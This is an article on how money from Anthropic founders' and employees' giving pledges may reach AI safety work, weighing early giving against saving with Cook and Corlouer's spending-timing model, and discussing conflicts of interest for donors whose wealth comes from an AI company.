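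The match also affects what employees support. One employee who had pledged half their equity to charities later wondered whether this was a mistake, because political giving might do enough good to outweigh the match and tax advantages of giving to charity. With a three-for-one match, a lobbying group would have to do at least four times as much good per dollar as a charity to make up for the lost match, even before counting the tax advantages.

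None of this money is certain. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic's share filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value has also changed quickly. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put them at $37.8 billion. By late October they were worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The sale raised that to $112 billion less than a month later, and a fall in the share price could reduce it just as fast.

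Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. Its ideas for the fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for donations from Anthropic employees.

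If a tenth of the founders' and employees' money went to AI safety and none of the fund's did, the field would receive about $18 billion, nearly ten times what its big outside funders expected to give in 2026.

### Giving before the new money arrives

Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years. It hopes that funding a larger field today will give future donors good places to send their money. It also thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and last year it started a team to work out what to do if that happens.

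In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) considers a donor with $200,000 to give to a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If the donor starts from an even split, giving the second $100,000 this year instead would increase the charity's funding for the year by about 9 per cent, whereas giving it next year would add only 1 per cent. Kaufman runs a biosecurity project and knows from experience that programmes take time to grow.

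The example applies best to a group that is short of money now and likely to attract the new donors later. If a laboratory already has money it can't spend, giving it more a year early achieves nothing. If Anthropic's employees are unlikely ever to support a group, a donation to it next year may be worth as much as one today. Kaufman's reasons to doubt the argument included the possibilities that the employees might prefer other causes and that the share sale might be a long way off, though the sale has now happened.

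New donors may also be slow to give. *how not to fundraise from anthropic staff* predicted that their money would reach donor-advised funds around the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Donors get a tax deduction when they put money into these accounts, but no law sets a deadline for passing it on to a working charity. American donor-advised funds held over $326 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than a third of the accounts make no grants in any given year.

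In Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks a sense of danger may make AI donors act with more urgency. The head of Daffy, a company that runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, expects them to give quickly, but he has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

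Existing funders can make sure that good projects and grantmakers are ready for these donors, though they can't make the donors give sooner. This preparation again means spending before the donors' money arrives.

### Saving for better opportunities

A donor who waits will know more about which research works. By 2028, for example, Resolution may have found out whether its mixture of theory and experiment is making progress, and the results of the many grants made in 2026 will be easier to judge. This matters most to people who think nobody can yet recognise good alignment research. But donors can't all wait, because they will learn little unless someone funds the research in the meantime.

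AI labour is also getting cheaper. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at designing experiments doubled every three months. If that continues for another year, $1 million will buy 16 times as much of this work as it does now. Models may not improve as quickly at judging which questions are worth asking, so a donor who saves everything may later be able to buy plenty of research but find too few people who can direct it.

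Training people now would increase the amount of AI research that donors could usefully buy later. In the earlier example with AI agents, each mentor could direct 18 projects a year. A field with 190 mentors could therefore direct 3,420 projects a year, compared with 2,520 for a field with 140. The $90 million spent on juniors would let donors pay for those 900 extra projects a year, provided that the projects still required human judgement then.

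Expanding before funding arrives is dangerous. For example, a laboratory with 20 staff and a budget of $5 million might expect a new donor to give $10 million a year and hire 40 more people at the same average cost. If the donor gives only half that amount, the laboratory must lay off 20 people, some of whom will have left good jobs to join. Many people in AI safety went through something similar when FTX collapsed.

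Gifts from Anthropic's employees should be safer than FTX's grants were in one respect. Kaufman told Transformer that nobody could claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the whole AI industry crashed, whereas FTX's failure put past grants at risk as well as future ones. A crash would still reduce later gifts. It could also hurt the field's largest existing donors, who depend partly on the same share price because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally.

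Sudden wealth can also change how people behave. *the funding conversation we left unfinished* was written in December 2025, as people in effective altruism began to discuss Anthropic's money. It says the movement's culture had changed markedly, and that the movement was only starting to come to terms with this when FTX failed.

Organisations can prepare to grow without committing to it. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to expanding. One was that many households had no phone, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for phones. An AI safety group could train managers or design larger projects, and wait for a signed grant before hiring staff. This costs much less than expanding early and having to shrink.

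### A model of how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, a single funder controls all the money meant for making AGI safe. Each year the funder can save money, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over the people developing AGI. The model counts trained researchers as part of the stock of research. With Cook's best guesses,

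yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

yearly change in influence = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 − 25% of existing influence

where c falls as more people compete to influence AI developers. Doubling a year's research spending therefore produces only 23 per cent more new research. The money that the funder saves grows by 20 per cent a year at first and 8.5 per cent later.

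Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and either can partly replace the other. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. A little preparation barely helps, further preparation helps a lot, and past a certain point more of it adds little again. The funder chooses yearly spending to maximise

the sum over all years of: chance that AGI arrives that year × chance of success with the preparation made by then × discount

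The discount falls by 2 per cent a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The percentages in the first column are the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, and each date is the one by which AGI has a 50 per cent chance of having arrived. Two cells give ranges because the article gives different figures in different places.

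| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3 per cent a year, less than in any of these cases. When making AGI safe is of medium difficulty and AGI is expected by 2030, the best schedule raises the chance of success by at least 39 per cent in relative terms, compared with spending 4 per cent every year. When AGI is hard to make safe and expected by 2050, the best schedule raises the chance by less than 2 per cent.

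The shape of the curve explains much of the pattern. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, the funder starts on the flat part, where a little more preparation barely helps, and its savings have decades to grow. If AGI is close, they have little time to grow. A funder unsure which case applies should spend less than the highest figures in the table. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary, the best simple plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent after that.

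The funder should spend faster if returns diminish less, and more slowly if its savings grow more slowly. With ten times as much money, it should spend a much larger share each year, because it can reach the steep part of the curve sooner. This roughly doubles the discounted chance of success, from 0.32 to 0.67.

Cook and Corlouer also considered the case where research becomes harder to speed up as it accumulates, as it would if progress depended on a few problems that only a few people could solve. They were surprised to find that the funder should then spend faster, and left the reason for later work. Believing that one rare insight matters most therefore isn't necessarily a reason to save.

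A second model replaces the stock of money with a stock of everything that can grow, including people, skills and trust. The funder can let this stock grow or use some of it for work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. A mentor faces a similar choice between training juniors and fixing a current AI model. If AGI is likely around 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first use no more than about 3 per cent of the stock a year for immediate work. If AGI is likely around 2030, the figure is 5 to 10 per cent.

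In the second model, work should be most intense after AGI's single most likely arrival date. A reader who replied to *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether this odd result discredited the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that the community's capacity is still growing faster than the chance of AGI's arrival is falling. The same reader thought the 2 per cent discount rate far too high, and a lower one would favour more saving.

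The models have about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook sometimes spent only five minutes choosing a value for one. They also assume that a dollar spent this year adds to the stock of research this year, with no delay for training, so they can't show that future mentors must be funded years before they are needed. Cook and Corlouer thought the models' biggest omission was research funded by others, which has become more important as AI companies' safety teams have grown.

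### How the inputs have changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer assumed that $4 billion was available for AI safety, based on a total of $32.3 billion for effective altruism. More than half of that total was the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, which vanished within weeks of the article's publication. His fortune also accounted for most of the growth behind their 20 per cent interest rate. Without it, past growth was about 7 per cent a year. Correcting either the available funding or the interest rate would have made the model recommend slower spending.

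More money may be available now than the model's starting figure. Even the $18 billion in the earlier illustration would be more than four times that figure. Spending 12 per cent of it a year, the rate the model gives for medium difficulty and AGI by 2040, would come to about $2.1 billion, and spending 30 per cent would come to $5.3 billion. Both are practical in the model, but a field with a limited number of mentors might not be able to use either amount in the first year.

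Expected arrival dates for AGI have moved closer. In October 2022 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, and Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. The table's first column describes a wait of about eight years, so that column now applies to someone who expects AGI around 2034. The table doesn't cover an arrival in 2029, though its pattern suggests spending very fast in that case.

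Funders may already have taken much of this advice. Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz had about $10 billion in March 2026, not counting his and Tuna's stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving expected to commit $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, much of it their money, which would be about 10 per cent of that sum. If the Anthropic stake were worth $20 billion, including it would lower the share to about 3 per cent, hardly higher than in 2022.

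AI labour could make late spending more productive. Cook and Corlouer considered a final period in which everyone knows that AGI is close and the funder quickly spends some of its savings. They thought doubling the spending then would produce less than 4 per cent more research, because only a few highly skilled people could still help. They noted that users of their model who expected powerful AI tools before AGI could set these returns much higher. A funder who can hire thousands of AI researchers at the last moment has a better reason to keep some money back, although an AI company might reserve its best models for itself at that time.

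### Donors whose wealth comes from an AI company

If much of the new money does reach safety research, the funders will have become rich from Anthropic, one of the companies that research is meant to keep safe. They may prefer research that makes Anthropic's products more reliable, or evaluations that help the company show it is acting responsibly, to campaigns to stop it from building more powerful AI.

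*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 forum essay, gives the fullest version of this argument. Anthropic's employees share colleagues, information, financial interests and often the same advisers on giving. If most of them choose similar groups, those groups will grow and their critics won't, even though nobody has told anyone what to fund. The essay compares this to doctors' education paid for by drug companies, which can come to favour the companies' products without anyone lying. On this view, a group loses its independence once it can no longer afford to publish findings that threaten its funders, even if it has no such findings yet.

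Some of the conditions for a conflict of interest already exist. Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who works there and led the policy's development, has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. He also co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Funders reject groups for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of bias.

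Groups can protect themselves by turning money down. METR told Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees. An evaluator that refuses some funding may grow more slowly than one that accepts all of it.

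There are good replies to this worry. Governments and foundations with no stake in AI companies also fund safety work. Thousands of employees may disagree with each other more than the staff of one large foundation do, so their money could make the field less dependent on a single view, as long as they don't all follow Coefficient Giving's advice. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, would be glad to see the employees spend money on improving an industry they understand. Anthropic has also shown some willingness to pay for rules that would bind it, as its gifts to the lobbying group Public First Action have reached $40 million this year, though a company can accept safeguards more easily than a halt.

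The essay predicts that over the following five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 per cent of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. The first prediction could easily come true. If other big funders kept giving $1.85 billion a year, Anthropic's founders and employees would need to give about $1.2 billion, less than 1 per cent of their pledges and matches at the sale price. The second would be harder to interpret, because those groups might also grow slowly if donors thought their campaigns were ineffective. A better test would compare groups that had criticised Anthropic with groups that had similar records but hadn't criticised it.

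Donors without ties to AI companies can act before anyone settles this. They could let Anthropic's employees fund the research that suits the company, and support groups that those employees are likely to avoid or that can't safely take their money. These groups have less reason than others to expect more funding in 2027, so independent donations should remain valuable to them after the new money arrives.
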